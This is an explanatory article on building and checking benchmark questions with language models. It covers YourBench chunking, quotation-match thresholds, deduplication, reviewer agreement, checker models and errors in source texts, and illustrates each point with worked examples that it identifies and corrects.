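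A program checked each question by finding relevant material in the official teaching plan, a single page of learning goals, and having a model try to answer from that material. A question counted as valid if the model produced a plausible answer. Of the questions written without the notes, 15% and 12% were valid, compared with 92% and 96% of those written with them. The questions written with the notes were also closer in meaning to the learning goals, with average similarity scores of 0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.58 and 0.55 for those written without them.

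These differences are large, but they only measure how well the questions fit the curriculum. Learning goals can't be used to confirm that a sum is right, and the study reports no check of the answer keys by teachers or anyone else. One question written without the notes asks for 5 + (−3) and gives the correct answer, 2. Abdul Wahid and colleagues describe such questions as correct but generic. This one fits the plan's goal of adding and subtracting integers, yet 88% of the questions from the same prompt failed the curriculum check, so the check may be rejecting some good questions.

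The prompts without notes also didn't include the learning goals. A fairer comparison would have included the one-page plan in those prompts, since GPT-4o may have known the mathematics and lacked only the syllabus.

The notes also introduced a new problem. Both published examples of questions written from them refer to a numbered example in the notes, such as "Example 5(d)", which a student or tested model without the notes cannot see. These two questions can still be solved only because they also print the calculation.

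### Where a source still matters

For well-known material, such as basic economics or school arithmetic, a good model can now write mostly correct answer keys from memory. But using a stronger question writer may not be enough to make a good test. Zheng and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.37) between how well models answered questions and how well they wrote them.

A model writing questions about a regulation published after its training cutoff has to guess or rely on the old rules unless it is given the text. The tested model's training data may also predate the regulation. If it does, a test from memory mainly measures when that data ends. A more useful test gives the tested model the regulation or lets it search.

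The same is true of private documents, such as a company's manual. Zheng and colleagues suggest that topic outlines could be used to build tests on private material without exposing the documents. An outline might list the company's refund policy as a topic, but unless it also includes the policy itself, the question writer has to make up the answer.

Giving the question writer a source text that the tested model lacks works best for rare public facts. Calderon and Yona found that leading models store rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recall them much less reliably. A writer with the text doesn't have to rely on recall and can write a correct answer key, while a tested model without the text still has a real chance of knowing the answer.

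*Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval* describes a test of this kind, based on a database of evidence about conservation measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three or four questions from each record, and 1,867 questions remained after filtering. For the version in which the tested models could not access the database, the researchers removed questions that referred directly to a record or asked only for the database's own rating of a measure's effectiveness. They warn that the remaining questions may contain inaccuracies.

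Those ratings are judgments, and other experts might rate the same evidence differently. Disputed facts raise the same problem. Suppose two histories give different figures for the troops that Lord Loudoun assembled at Halifax. A model writing the question from memory may choose either figure or mix them up. With one of the histories as its source, it can give that historian's figure, but the question then has to name the historian. Otherwise, a tested model that has learned the other figure would be marked wrong for an equally defensible answer.

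## How a document is turned into questions with quoted evidence

*YourBench* turns a user's documents into tests. A company manual or a new regulation can run to hundreds of pages, far more than any one question requires, so the system works in stages. It converts the files to plain text, cuts the text into chunks, and summarises each document. Several language models then use the summary and chunks to write questions and answers, with word-for-word quotations as evidence. Finally, programs remove items whose quotations don't match the text and merge nearly identical questions. The software is free, and its developers have published more than 150,000 items it produced.

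### Converting and cutting the document

*YourBench* accepts PDFs, Word files, web pages and text files and converts them all to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, lists and tables with ordinary characters. PDFs are often hard to convert. Breuer and Meyer (2024), in *Focusing on Students, not Machines*, explain that a PDF stores text by its position on the page rather than in reading order, so software has to work out how columns and tables fit together. A scanned page may contain no text.

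Errors in converting a document to text are hard to catch later. If the conversion puts a number in the wrong column of a table, the question writer will copy the wrong number, and a checker who has only the converted text will find that the answer matches it.

The next stage cuts the text into chunks. Breuer and Meyer did this because 2024 models had limited input lengths and often missed parts of a long input. Newer models handle long inputs much better, but chunks still help spread the questions over the whole document. They also let a checker compare an item with a page or two instead of a whole book.

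In the original design, *YourBench* splits a document into chunks by meaning. A program converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence's meaning as a direction in space. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the sentences are. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and close to 0 when the sentences have little in common. Where consecutive sentences differ sharply, the topic has probably changed, and the program can start a new chunk. Length limits keep chunks from becoming very short or very long.

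The software has changed since then. The description of *Yourbench Simple Example*, a dataset from version 0.6.0, lists chunks cut by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). This method is simpler, but it can cut the text anywhere. If it cuts between a sentence that introduces the Fortress of Louisbourg and one that begins "French ships defended it in 1757", the second chunk has the date but not the name of the fortress. A question writer given only that chunk has to ask a vague question or guess the name.

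Breuer and Meyer counted how often cuts like this occur in a 45-page German script for a university course on databases. They marked by hand which passages had to stay together. Cutting at every page break split such passages 27 times, and cutting every three pages split them 7 times. Their own method uses an image model to recognise headings, lists and tables on the page, and cuts mainly at the largest headings. It split none of the passages, and its chunks averaged 626 tokens, compared with 1,084 for the three-page chunks. The script had clear headings, and Breuer and Meyer point out that the method would do worse on lecture slides, where every page may have its own heading.

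### How much depends on the chunk

Breuer and Meyer then had GPT-4o write questions from chunks of the script. A second prompt had the model answer each question, finding evidence in the chunk before giving the answer. They graded 75 random questions by hand and found that 80% were grounded, meaning they used only information from the document. They judged the answers separately and found 85% correct.

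Most of the faults came from a few chunks that were too short or had little useful content. Removing those chunks left 55 questions, of which 95% were grounded and 91% had correct answers. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, improved less, from 83% to 89% grounded and from 75% to 80% correct.

These gains are optimistic estimates, because Breuer and Meyer chose which chunks to remove after seeing which had produced bad questions. With a new document, a test maker would have to recognise poor chunks in advance. Setting a minimum chunk length, as they suggest, would exclude some of them, but not a long list of references or a table of contents.

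For GPT-4o, the percentages imply that about 12 of the 15 ungrounded questions came from the poor chunks, but only about 6 of the 11 wrong answers did. The other five wrong answers came from chunks that seemed good. Using better chunks is therefore an easy way to get better questions, but it leaves many of the wrong answers in place. Removing the poor chunks also discarded about eight grounded questions.

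Breuer and Meyer did not grade questions from page-sized chunks, so their results don't show how much the careful cutting itself improved the questions.

### Why the question writer also gets a summary

A chunk contains the exact wording and details, but it may not make clear what the document is about. *YourBench* therefore adds a summary of the whole document to the prompt. In the Louisbourg example, the summary might mention that the text covers the war between Britain and France in North America and that the French held Louisbourg in 1757. The question writer can then name the fortress and the war, which makes the question self-contained. The summary also helps the question writer tell important points from passing remarks.

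The summary can't replace the chunk, because a summary of a long document leaves out most of the facts that make good questions. It also can't supply exact quotes from the original text as evidence.

For long documents, version 0.6.0 summarises each chunk separately and then combines the results, according to the description of *Yourbench Simple Example*. A language model writes these summaries, so they can contain mistakes. If the summary places Louisbourg in Newfoundland instead of on Cape Breton Island, the question writer might ask when the French defended "the Newfoundland fortress of Louisbourg", with 1757 as the key and an exact quotation from the chunk. The key and the quotation would be correct, but the question would contain a false statement that checking only the quotation would miss.

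### Prompts for one chunk and for several

*YourBench* uses two prompts. One gives the question writer the summary and a single chunk. The other gives it the summary and several chunks from the same document, and asks for questions that need more than one of them. In both cases the model returns its output in a fixed structure that a program can read. For Louisbourg, an item might look like this:

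- **Question:** In what year did French naval deployments defend the Fortress of Louisbourg?
- **Answer:** 1757
- **Quotation:** "French naval deployments in 1757 defended Louisbourg"
- **Type:** factual
- **Difficulty:** 3 out of 10

The type comes from a list of ten, which also includes analytical and conceptual questions. The difficulty is only the question writer's estimate, made before any tested model has answered the question.

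A question that draws on several chunks might ask whether Fort Oswego or Fort William Henry fell first, when one chunk gives the date for Oswego and another the date for William Henry. However, the system combines chunks at random, so they may have no useful connection. The question writer then has to force a link or write a question that one chunk can answer alone. The later check on quotations doesn't rule out single-chunk questions, because an item can pass with all its quotations from the same chunk.

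Several models, both proprietary and open-weight, write questions for the same documents. This produces more varied questions than one model would, and makes the test depend less on any single model's tendencies and mistakes. Using several models does not make the test neutral, since a tested model may still share errors with the models that wrote the questions.

The current *YourBench* software also lets users design their own output structure. An example in its documentation has fields for the question, answer and difficulty but none for quotations, so anyone who copies it loses the evidence that makes the items easy to check.

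### Checking the quotations

Language models sometimes misquote or invent a quotation, so a program compares each quotation with the chunk. It finds the stretch of the chunk most similar to the quotation and scores the match from 0 to 1, so a short quotation can get a perfect score even if the chunk is long. The score comes from the Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

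If an item has n quotations with match scores r₁ to rₙ, its overall score is their mean:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

*YourBench* keeps the item if this score is above 0.85. The check needs no language model and almost no compute, and it removes many items with made-up evidence.

Models often make harmless changes when they copy text, so requiring exact quotations would be too strict. *Génération de Questions-réponses expertes* (Vartampetian, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold in YourExpertBench+, a version of the system for engineering papers. The threshold is meant to allow for differences in equation formatting, missing reference marks, and changes to bold text or lists.

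Averaging the scores can let a bad quotation through, however, because a good one raises the mean. Suppose an item asks why Louisbourg held out in 1757 and gives two quotations. The first, about the date, is exact and scores 1.00. The second should support the reason, but the question writer has reworded it heavily, and it scores 0.72. The mean is 0.86, so the item passes, even though the only quotation supporting the reason would have failed on its own.

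The problem grows with the number of quotations. If all but one of an item's n quotations are exact, the remaining one only has to score above 1 − 0.15n, which is 0.70 for two quotations, 0.55 for three and 0.40 for four. Two unrelated English sentences can reach 0.40 just by sharing common letters. Requiring every quotation to pass on its own would fix this, but it would also discard some good items because of one badly formatted equation.

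Even a single quotation can pass with a serious error. "French naval deployments in 1757 defended Louisbourg" has 52 characters, counting spaces. If the question writer changes 1757 to 1756, only one character is wrong, and the quotation scores about 0.98. A wrong digit often matters more than a paraphrase of the whole sentence, but it barely lowers the score. Requiring all numbers in a quotation to match the chunk exactly would be an easy improvement.

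The right threshold depends on the texts. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) tested three thresholds on a related task, matching titles to decide whether 115 citations in model outputs referred to real papers. At 80%, 24 made-up citations passed. At 90%, only 8 did, but the number of real citations rejected rose from 1 to 3. Raising the threshold to 95% left overall accuracy unchanged but rejected nearly 18% of the real citations. Titles are shorter than most quotations, so these results don't show that 0.90 would be better for test questions, but they do suggest that checking a sample by hand is worthwhile before choosing a threshold.

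### When the quotation is exact and the answer is wrong

Suppose the question is "In what year did an enemy first attack Louisbourg?" The question writer gives 1757 as the key and quotes the sentence about the French naval deployments exactly. The quotation scores 1.00, but it only shows that the French defended the fortress in 1757, not that nobody had attacked it before. Troops from New England had besieged and captured it in 1745. No threshold can catch this error, because the quotation is accurate.

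One item that Breuer and Meyer print asks for a database query that returns every order with a delivery date. The reference answer instead searches a different table for visitors who share a first name with another visitor. GPT-4o may have copied this query from the course script, in which case it would get full marks on a quotation check.

The check compares the quotation with the chunk, but not with the answer. Comparing it with the answer requires judging meaning, which some systems leave to a second language model.

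### Merging questions that are nearly the same

When several models write questions from the same chunk, many of the questions overlap. Four models given the Louisbourg paragraph might all write a question about the year of the French defence. *YourBench* turns every question into an embedding and uses DBSCAN, a standard clustering method, to group questions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. It keeps only the most central question from each group.

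The remaining question gets a weight in proportion to the size of its group. If wᵢ is the weight of question i, and yᵢ is 1 when the tested model answers it correctly and 0 when it doesn't, a weighted score is:

weighted score = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose three questions remain, from groups of six, one and one. A model that gets only the first question right scores 33% if the questions count equally and 75% if they are weighted by group size.

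The weighting assumes that a point many question writers asked about is probably important in the document. This is reasonable, but a large group can also form because the models tend to write the same kind of question. They will write more questions about an obvious date than about a subtle argument, regardless of importance. Weights also increase the effect of a wrong key on the score. If the key to the first question in the example is wrong, three quarters of the score depends on a mistake.

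Questions with similar wording can have different answers. "In what year did the French capture Fort Oswego?" and "In what year did the French capture Fort William Henry?" differ only in the name of the fort, so their embeddings may be very close. But the answers are 1756 and 1757, and merging the questions would lose a fact. Comparing the answers before merging would prevent this.

DBSCAN can also link questions through a chain, so if question A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can end up in one group even if A and C are fairly different. If A and C each have a similarity of 0.9 with B, their similarity with each other can be as low as 0.62. Vartampetian and colleagues still expect the 0.9 threshold to group only questions that are almost identical and usually rest on the same quotations.

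### What the human review measured

For *YourBench*, 20 annotators reviewed about 2,000 questions generated from Tempora, its collection of recent documents. Three people rated each question. They judged about 85% of the questions valid, on average across the models that wrote them.

A valid question had to be clear, make sense, and have an answer in the source text. These criteria apply only to the question, so it can meet all three even if the stored answer is wrong, such as 1756 when the paragraph gives 1757. The share of items with a correct stored answer could therefore be lower than 85%. The 15% of questions that were not valid is also a large share for a test that people might use without further checks.

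The annotators' agreement, measured by a statistic called Gwet's AC1, was 0.71. AC1 is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For ratings with two possible values it is:

AC1 = (A − C) / (1 − C), with C = 2p(1 − p)

Here A is how often two annotators give a question the same rating, and p is the share of all ratings that are "valid". If p is 0.85, an AC1 of 0.71 means that two annotators agreed about 78% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 75% expected if each had marked 85% of the questions valid at random. If p is 0.80, the figures are about 80% and 68%, a wider gap.

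When most ratings are the same, AC1 is higher than more familiar statistics such as Cohen's kappa because it attributes less of the agreement to chance. There are good reasons to use it in such cases, but the annotators often disagreed about which questions were bad, so the overall rate of about 85% is more reliable than the verdict on any particular question.

Validity also varied between the models that wrote the questions. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 96% of its questions judged valid, but its questions were much less varied. A model can avoid mistakes by asking only a few kinds of simple questions, but a test made only of those would cover less of the document. A test maker may reasonably accept more invalid questions from a model that writes more varied ones, provided that someone removes the invalid questions afterwards. Using several models is a compromise between validity and variety.

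### YourExpertBench+ and its stricter filters

Vartampetian and colleagues changed most stages of the pipeline to write questions in French about hydraulic engineering (dams, rivers and water systems). Their sources were 350 academic papers and theses with about 2.5 million words. They converted these with Docling, which preserves headings, tables and formulas, and then split the text by section and subsection instead of by changes in meaning between sentences. Each chunk could have up to 3,000 tokens.

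For questions that need several chunks, the system now looks for two to five that belong together, instead of combining them at random as it did before. It starts with explicit references such as "see Section 5.11", and also uses chunks from the same part of a document and chunks from different parts whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.8. This should produce more natural questions, although Vartampetian and colleagues did not compare the two methods. In early trials, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often wrote questions that were supposed to need several chunks but needed only one.

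The new system also replaces the model-written summary with sentences taken from the paper, which usually has an abstract and an introduction. This removes one source of invented details. The system prompts the model to write as an expert in the field and to produce open questions instead of multiple-choice ones.

The biggest change comes after the quotation check and the merging of duplicates, which keep the thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9. A program then removes questions with phrases like "according to the text" or "in this chapter". Next, a language model reads each remaining question without its source and checks whether it is clear and self-contained. In a second pass, the model is given the question, the answer and the source, and checks, among other things, whether the source answers the question and whether the answer is faithful to the source.

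Four question writers produced 102,867 items, of which 13,041 survived:

| Reason for removal | Share of the original items |
|---|---|
| Not in French | 1.1% |
| Quotations did not match | 13.1% |
| Near-duplicate question | 17.6% |
| Failed the final screening | 55.6% |

The screening removed about four fifths of the items that had passed the earlier filters, mostly because the questions were not self-contained. Checking for an exact quotation can't catch this fault, because the fault is in what the question leaves out. A test maker who relies only on quotations and duplicate removal could therefore keep many questions that make no sense without the document.

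The screening may have rejected many good questions, because a language model made most of the decisions and experts have yet to review the results. The four-fifths rejection rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many items were bad. It is also hard to compare with the 85% of valid questions in the *YourBench* review, because the documents, prompts and criteria were different.

Which model did better depended on the filter. The quotation check rejected 49% of the items from Llama-3.3-70B but only 11% of those from Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Llama must have written few of the items, since the overall loss at this stage was only 13.1%. Qwen also wrote the most varied questions, 94% of them unique. But the final screening rejected about 79% of Qwen's remaining items, compared with about 68% of Llama's.

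Vartampetian and colleagues used most of the surviving items for training and kept 1,642 for testing. Training on the first group raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 39 to 45 correct answers out of 106 on a separate hydraulics test. This is a modest gain on a short test and, as with the Self-Instruct data, it is weak evidence that the keys are right.

The prompts also include an instruction to avoid questions that a reader could answer by copying from the text. This makes the test more useful for engineers, whose work involves interpreting what they read, but it makes the quotations weaker evidence for the answers. A checker can find a date in the quoted sentence, but if the answer explains why a dam design failed, an engineer has to judge whether the explanation follows from the facts, even if the quotation establishes them.

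## When the source supports an answer, and when the answer is true

An exact quotation doesn't guarantee that the key follows from the source, and a key that does follow may still be false. Test makers need true keys, but most automatic checks only compare an item with its source.

A quotation can be exact and true but describe the wrong year. Nebraska's minimum wage was $4.25 an hour on 1 January 1997 and $5.15 a year later. Suppose a benchmark item asks for the 1997 rate, has $5.15 as its reference answer, and quotes a sentence about 1998 as evidence. The quotation would pass a check that it matches the source text, but it would not support the answer.

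In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built 959 multiple-choice questions around mismatches like this one, where a true statement concerns a different time, place or person from the question. They tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each on questions it had already answered correctly unaided. After reading the misleading statement, the models switched to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. In a separate task, they recognised only 62.4% of the mismatches. Larger models that reason before answering would probably do better, but a checking model can overlook the same mismatch as the question writer.

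A key can also follow from its source and be false. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues found a Wikipedia table that gives 1492 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, 2025). He was born that year and received the title in 1515. A question writer with only the table would make 1492 the key, and a checker with only the table would approve it.

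An answer can also be true but contradict the source. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. The answer "odourless" is true, but it contradicts the passage. Researchers often call agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with the world "factuality", as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) does.

Failing to support a claim is different from contradicting it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, express this in logical notation. If S is the source and k is a claim in the key, then:

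- S ⊨ k means that the source gives enough evidence for the claim
- S ⊨ ¬k means that the source contradicts the claim
- if neither holds, the claim is unsupported but may well be true.

They study how to grade responses against short reference answers. They collected human judgments of 900 responses and compared them with those of seven models. For most combinations of judge and tested model, the judge agreed more closely with people when asked whether the response was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it. The wording of a prompt therefore affects which claim a checking model tests.

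A source seems to prevent invented details better than it prevents faulty reasoning. In *Structural Entropy Guided Agent for Detecting and Repairing Knowledge Deficiencies in LLMs* (2025), a model wrote questions from chains of linked facts, and people checked 501 of them. 8 answers (1.6%) mentioned something absent from the facts, but 98 (19.6%) did not follow from them. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports a similar gap for citations in models' answers to biomedical research questions. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but 16% did not support the claim according to one judging model, and 11% according to another.

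### An audit of 120 textbook questions

Majurski and Matuszek had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, write questions from six free OpenStax textbooks. They then graded 20 random items from each subject by hand, checking whether the source supported the answer and whether the answer was correct.

| Subject | Correct | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 | 20 |
| Physics | 19 | 14 |
| Chemistry | 18 | 15 |
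| Computer science | 18 | 18 |
| Mathematics | 18 | 18 |
| Psychology | 18 | 19 |
| Total | 111 of 120 | 104 of 120 |

Nine incorrect items out of 120 is an error rate of 7.5%. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%.

The 7.5% includes badly formed items as well as items with false keys. Both computer science failures were questions that referred to a text the tested model would not see. In mathematics, one question left out information it needed, and another asked for an example of an equation, though many would be correct. The clearest false key is for a physics question about a person bending forward against a wall. According to the key, choosing a different pivot removes the torque that the person's muscles have to supply, but the choice of pivot only changes how one does the calculation.

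Majurski and Matuszek marked that item as supported because the textbook chunk contained the necessary information. That standard is looser than requiring the key to follow from the chunk, so 104 is probably a slight overcount by the stricter standard.

The grades for support and correctness often disagreed. The totals and the published explanations imply that at least 10 of the 16 unsupported items were graded correct, and that at least 3 of the 9 incorrect items were graded supported. A test maker who kept only supported items would have discarded many correct answers and kept some incorrect ones.

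In earlier experiments with other question writers, Majurski and Matuszek saw grounding fail in two ways. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, often invented irrelevant content, and OpenAI's o4-mini added knowledge from its memory. Invented content can easily make a key false. Added knowledge may be true, but a checker can't confirm the key from the chunk. O4-mini's questions were less grounded than those of a much smaller Google model, so a more capable question writer doesn't necessarily stay closer to its source.

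In the textbook audit, most of the unsupported items either contained added knowledge or referred to the document. Some of the additions were trivial. One physics item failed because the chunk did not state that ½mv² approaches ½mc² as the speed v nears the speed of light, c, although this follows from substituting c for v.

Other additions matter more. One question describes a 10-cm pacemaker lead that moves at 10 cm per second in an MRI scanner and produces 20 millivolts. The key correctly gives the field strength as 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 2 tesla, but it also includes a claim that the chunk did not cover, that the scanner is unlikely to disturb the pacemaker. The reviewers accepted this claim, but it is doubtful because a scanner's rapidly changing fields can induce currents in pacemaker leads, which is one reason hospitals take precautions with these patients.

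The reviewers also passed a chemistry item whose key is false. It uses the equation ΔG = ΔH − TΔS, and a process can happen by itself if ΔG is negative. According to the key, ΔG for melting table salt is positive at 500 °C and negative at 700 °C. But salt melts at about 801 °C, so ΔG is still positive at 700 °C. The reviewers noticed that the equation was missing from the chunk, but not that the answer was wrong. The key's explanation is convincing because higher temperatures do favour melting.

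Another item uses a figure of 2.4% for Germany's renewable share of electricity in 2020, which makes the 2030 target of 65% a 27-fold increase. The real share was about 45%. Majurski and Matuszek noted that the table in the chunk lacked some renewable data, and counted the answer as correct only relative to that table. If this item and the salt item count as errors, the error rate rises to 11 in 120, or 9.2%.

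### The stainless-steel question

One of the two chemistry items that failed the audit asks what the protective films on the Statue of Liberty and on stainless steel consist of, how the text describes them, and whether it says they can repair themselves. According to the textbook, the chromium in stainless steel collects near the surface, "where it corrodes and forms" an oxide layer that protects the iron. The key has "chromium oxide" instead of "an oxide layer", and the reviewers called this change wrong.

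The chemistry supports the key. The film on stainless steel is mainly chromium oxide, usually with some iron oxides and hydroxides, so "chromium oxide" is a simplification, but a chemistry teacher would accept it.

The key also arguably follows from the text. If chromium corrodes and forms an oxide layer, the layer would naturally be read as an oxide of chromium. A checker who requires the exact words in the source would call the key unsupported, while one who allows obvious inferences would call it supported. Even the stricter checker should not call the key false for lack of support, because the text does not contradict it.

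The item should still fail because the question is not self-contained. It depends on how "the text" describes the films and what it leaves out, and a tested model does not have the text. The key's answer about the statue is also weak. The question asks for the film's composition, but the key only describes copper oxides reacting with substances in the air, without naming the copper sulphates and carbonates that make up the green film. The reviewers mentioned the reliance on the text but not the vague answer about copper.

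Labelling such items only as "incorrect" doesn't show what needs fixing. Replacing "chromium oxide" with "an oxide layer" would bring the reference answer strictly in line with the source, but it would make the answer less informative without fixing the real faults.

### A second model that sees only the source

A second model can do much of this checking. It receives only the source, question and reference answer, and judges whether the source supports the answer. Limiting it to these makes it more likely to notice anything the question writer added from memory, although the checker may also rely on its own memory.

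Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, used this check on questions about German law that were meant for training rather than testing. A model wrote the questions from sections of statutes at four levels of difficulty, from the content of a single clause to scenarios that require several sections. A reviewing model was then given only the statute text and rejected an item if the text could not answer the question, if the answer relied on anything outside the text, or if the item repeated another one.

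The reviewer kept 23,905 of 31,777 items and removed about a quarter. Many of the rejected items were repeats, so that fraction is not an error rate. Most rejections came from the two easiest levels, where repeats were most common.

At the hardest level, the reviewer accepted all 441 items. The question writer had instructions to write nothing when the sections did not combine naturally, so these items may have been unusually good. But combining several sections also creates more chances for reasoning errors, and the reviewer may have missed some.

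*RARE* (2026) covers tests for search systems in finance, law and patents, and uses language models to filter the questions. Eight researchers reviewed 240 of the filters' acceptances and 240 of their rejections. They judged that 110 of the rejected items should have passed and 20 of the accepted items should have failed.

*RARE* gives the rate of missed faults as 4.2%, which is 20 out of all 480 decisions. The share of accepted items that are bad matters more to someone using the finished test, and it is 8.3%. Discarding good items is often acceptable because a model can easily write more, but even with a strict filter, about one in twelve accepted items can be bad.

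Two screening models may also flag different problems. For *MISLEADQA*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 check 1,100 candidate items. Astra flagged 118 and Opus flagged 239, but only 91 items appeared in both sets. A person then reviewed all 266 flagged items and kept 155 unchanged, so most of the flagged items were false alarms or had faults too minor to matter. Together, the models found more possible faults than either did alone, but reviewing them required more human work.

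The order of the steps may also matter. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, requires the checking model to solve a question independently before judging the key. The medical audit in *From Small to Large* did the same, and also hid the tested models' answers from the auditor. Solving the question first should make it harder for a checker to accept a plausible key and invent a justification for it.

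### Answering the question again

Another check has a model answer the question from the source and compares the result with the key. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, introduced this method to make training data. They used three separately trained versions of BERT, an early Google language model, in four steps:

1. From a passage about the 1903 World Series, the first model picks out an answer, "1903".
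2. The second model sees the passage and the answer and writes a question, "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. The third model sees the passage and the question and gives its own answer.
4. The program keeps the item if the two answers match.

Here the third model also answered "1903", so the item passed. The excerpt in the paper mentions only "boston", so the question writer seems to have supplied the team's name from memory. The check did not detect this because the year was still easy to find.

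Alberti and colleagues inspected 90 items by hand. Of the 46 that had passed the check, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed. The check therefore helped a lot, but most of the items it kept were still wrong. With the models trained on SQuAD, only 2.4 million of 8 million items passed. If the hand-checked rates held for that whole run, the check discarded about as many correct items as it kept.

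Today's models make far fewer mistakes on passages like these, so the 39% is mainly of historical interest. Models trained on the filtered data did better than those trained on the same kind of data unfiltered. *PAQ* (2021) later used the idea on a larger scale, reducing 279 million generated questions to 65 million with a consistency filter.

Later results were less clear. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write new passages and questions about COVID-19, privacy policies and technical support. GPT-4 then answered its own questions again, and the researchers trained a smaller model on only the items whose two answers matched. Compared with training on unfiltered data, this filtering raised the share of exactly correct answers in two of six set-ups, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. The technical-support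 test had only nine questions, so two of the six comparisons are very weak evidence.

GPT-4 had also invented the passages. If a passage about COVID-19 gave a wrong incubation period, GPT-4 could write a question about it, find the same wrong number again, and keep the item because the two answers matched.

Having a model answer the question again from the passage is good at catching careless copying and questions that the passage doesn't settle. It cannot detect errors in the source, because both answers come from the same text. It also misses questions that are not self-contained. A model given the Louisbourg paragraph will answer 1757 every time it is asked "In what year did these deployments defend the fortress?" Asking again without the paragraph would help expose this fault, but a wrong answer could also mean that the question is hard.

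### Mistakes that the writer and checker share

A second answer is only useful if the checker doesn't make the same mistake as the question writer. Let e be the share of wrong keys before the check, m the chance that the checker repeats a mistake, and f the chance that it rejects a correct key. After the check, the share of wrong keys is:

e·m / (e·m + (1 − e)(1 − f))

Suppose that 7.5% of the keys are wrong and the checker rejects 10% of the correct ones. If the checker repeats one mistake in ten (m = 0.1), the share of wrong keys falls to 0.9%. If it repeats six in ten, the share falls only to 5.1%. If it repeats every mistake, the share rises to 8.3%, because the check removes only correct items.

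Using the same model for both jobs therefore makes little sense when another is available. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommended using a different, preferably stronger, model as the checker. A closely related model may be almost as bad as the same one. Kim and colleagues found that when two related Llama models, one of which extends the other to handle images, were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time.

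A model from another company may not be independent either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same questions correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 after adjustments for extreme values, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families. Kim and colleagues did find more agreement within a company, but they used different tasks. Both studies suggest that switching companies solves only part of the problem.

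One cause is a shared source of false information. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test of graduate-level knowledge, reports that when several leading models make the same error, they have often memorised explanations from exercise websites that give wrong answers. A checker that has memorised the same error could reject a correct reference answer.

These studies concern answers from memory. A checker that has the source can rely less on memory, so it should share fewer mistakes with the question writer. The risk of shared mistakes is greatest where the key goes beyond the source, as in the salt question, because the checker then has to rely on memory.

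Agreement between two checkers doesn't rule out errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined a set of factual comparisons whose makers had kept a label only when two judging models agreed on it. About half of the 20 most suspicious items had a wrong label. Because these items were chosen for being suspicious, the result doesn't show how common such errors are.

### False, outdated and conflicting sources

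Even a perfect comparison of an answer with its source doesn't check whether the source is true. For *MISLEADQA*, six people reviewed a sample of 150 finished items, with two reviewers per item. They checked whether each statement supported its intended answer for the intended time, place or person. Both reviewers approved 149 items. In the other item, the question named Jamie Elliott but the statements named James Harry Elliott, and one of the two reviewers objected.

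Wang and colleagues had already checked the items against their sources, and they told the reviewers to assume that the source facts were correct. The 99.3% pass rate therefore does not measure how many reference answers are true.

Wikipedia is fairly reliable, but a large test based on it will still contain some errors. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 random facts from it and used a language model with search to look for contradictions elsewhere on the site. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the 700. The search may have missed some contradictions, and a sampled fact may be true even if another statement contradicts it, so 3.3% is not a direct estimate of how many facts are false.

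The problem also affects tests. In AmbigQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, 4.0% of the answers contradicted something else on the site. In a larger collection of contradictions, more than half involved numbers, and 42% of those numbers differed by exactly one. Many of these were dates. Dating the defence of Louisbourg to 1756 would be a very ordinary error for a source.

A checking model can't be relied on to correct a false source, even if it can answer the question correctly without it. When Wang and colleagues gave models a false statement about questions they had answered correctly unaided, the models switched to the false answer 75.4% of the time. Adding a correct statement reduced this to 21.0%, but the rate depended heavily on order. It was 3.9% when the correct statement came first and 38.1% when the false one did. So a second source helps, but the checker needs an explicit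 instruction to look for conflicts, and a person may have to settle them.

Finding the conflicting source is often the hardest part. Semnani and colleagues gave their system to eight experienced Wikipedia editors, who found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools. Without human help, the best system scored 75.1% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation of consistent and inconsistent facts scores 100%. That score makes the system more useful for suggesting facts to check than for deciding which answer keys to remove.

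Other sources were correct when written but are now out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that popular question sets remain in wide use without systematic updates, and that old passages can lead models towards obsolete answers. The German-law reviewer would also approve an answer based on a repealed section if that section was the text it received. Putting a date in the question prevents much of this problem. "What is the minimum wage in Nebraska?" needs a new reference answer whenever the law changes the rate, but a question about the rate on 1 January 1997 does not.

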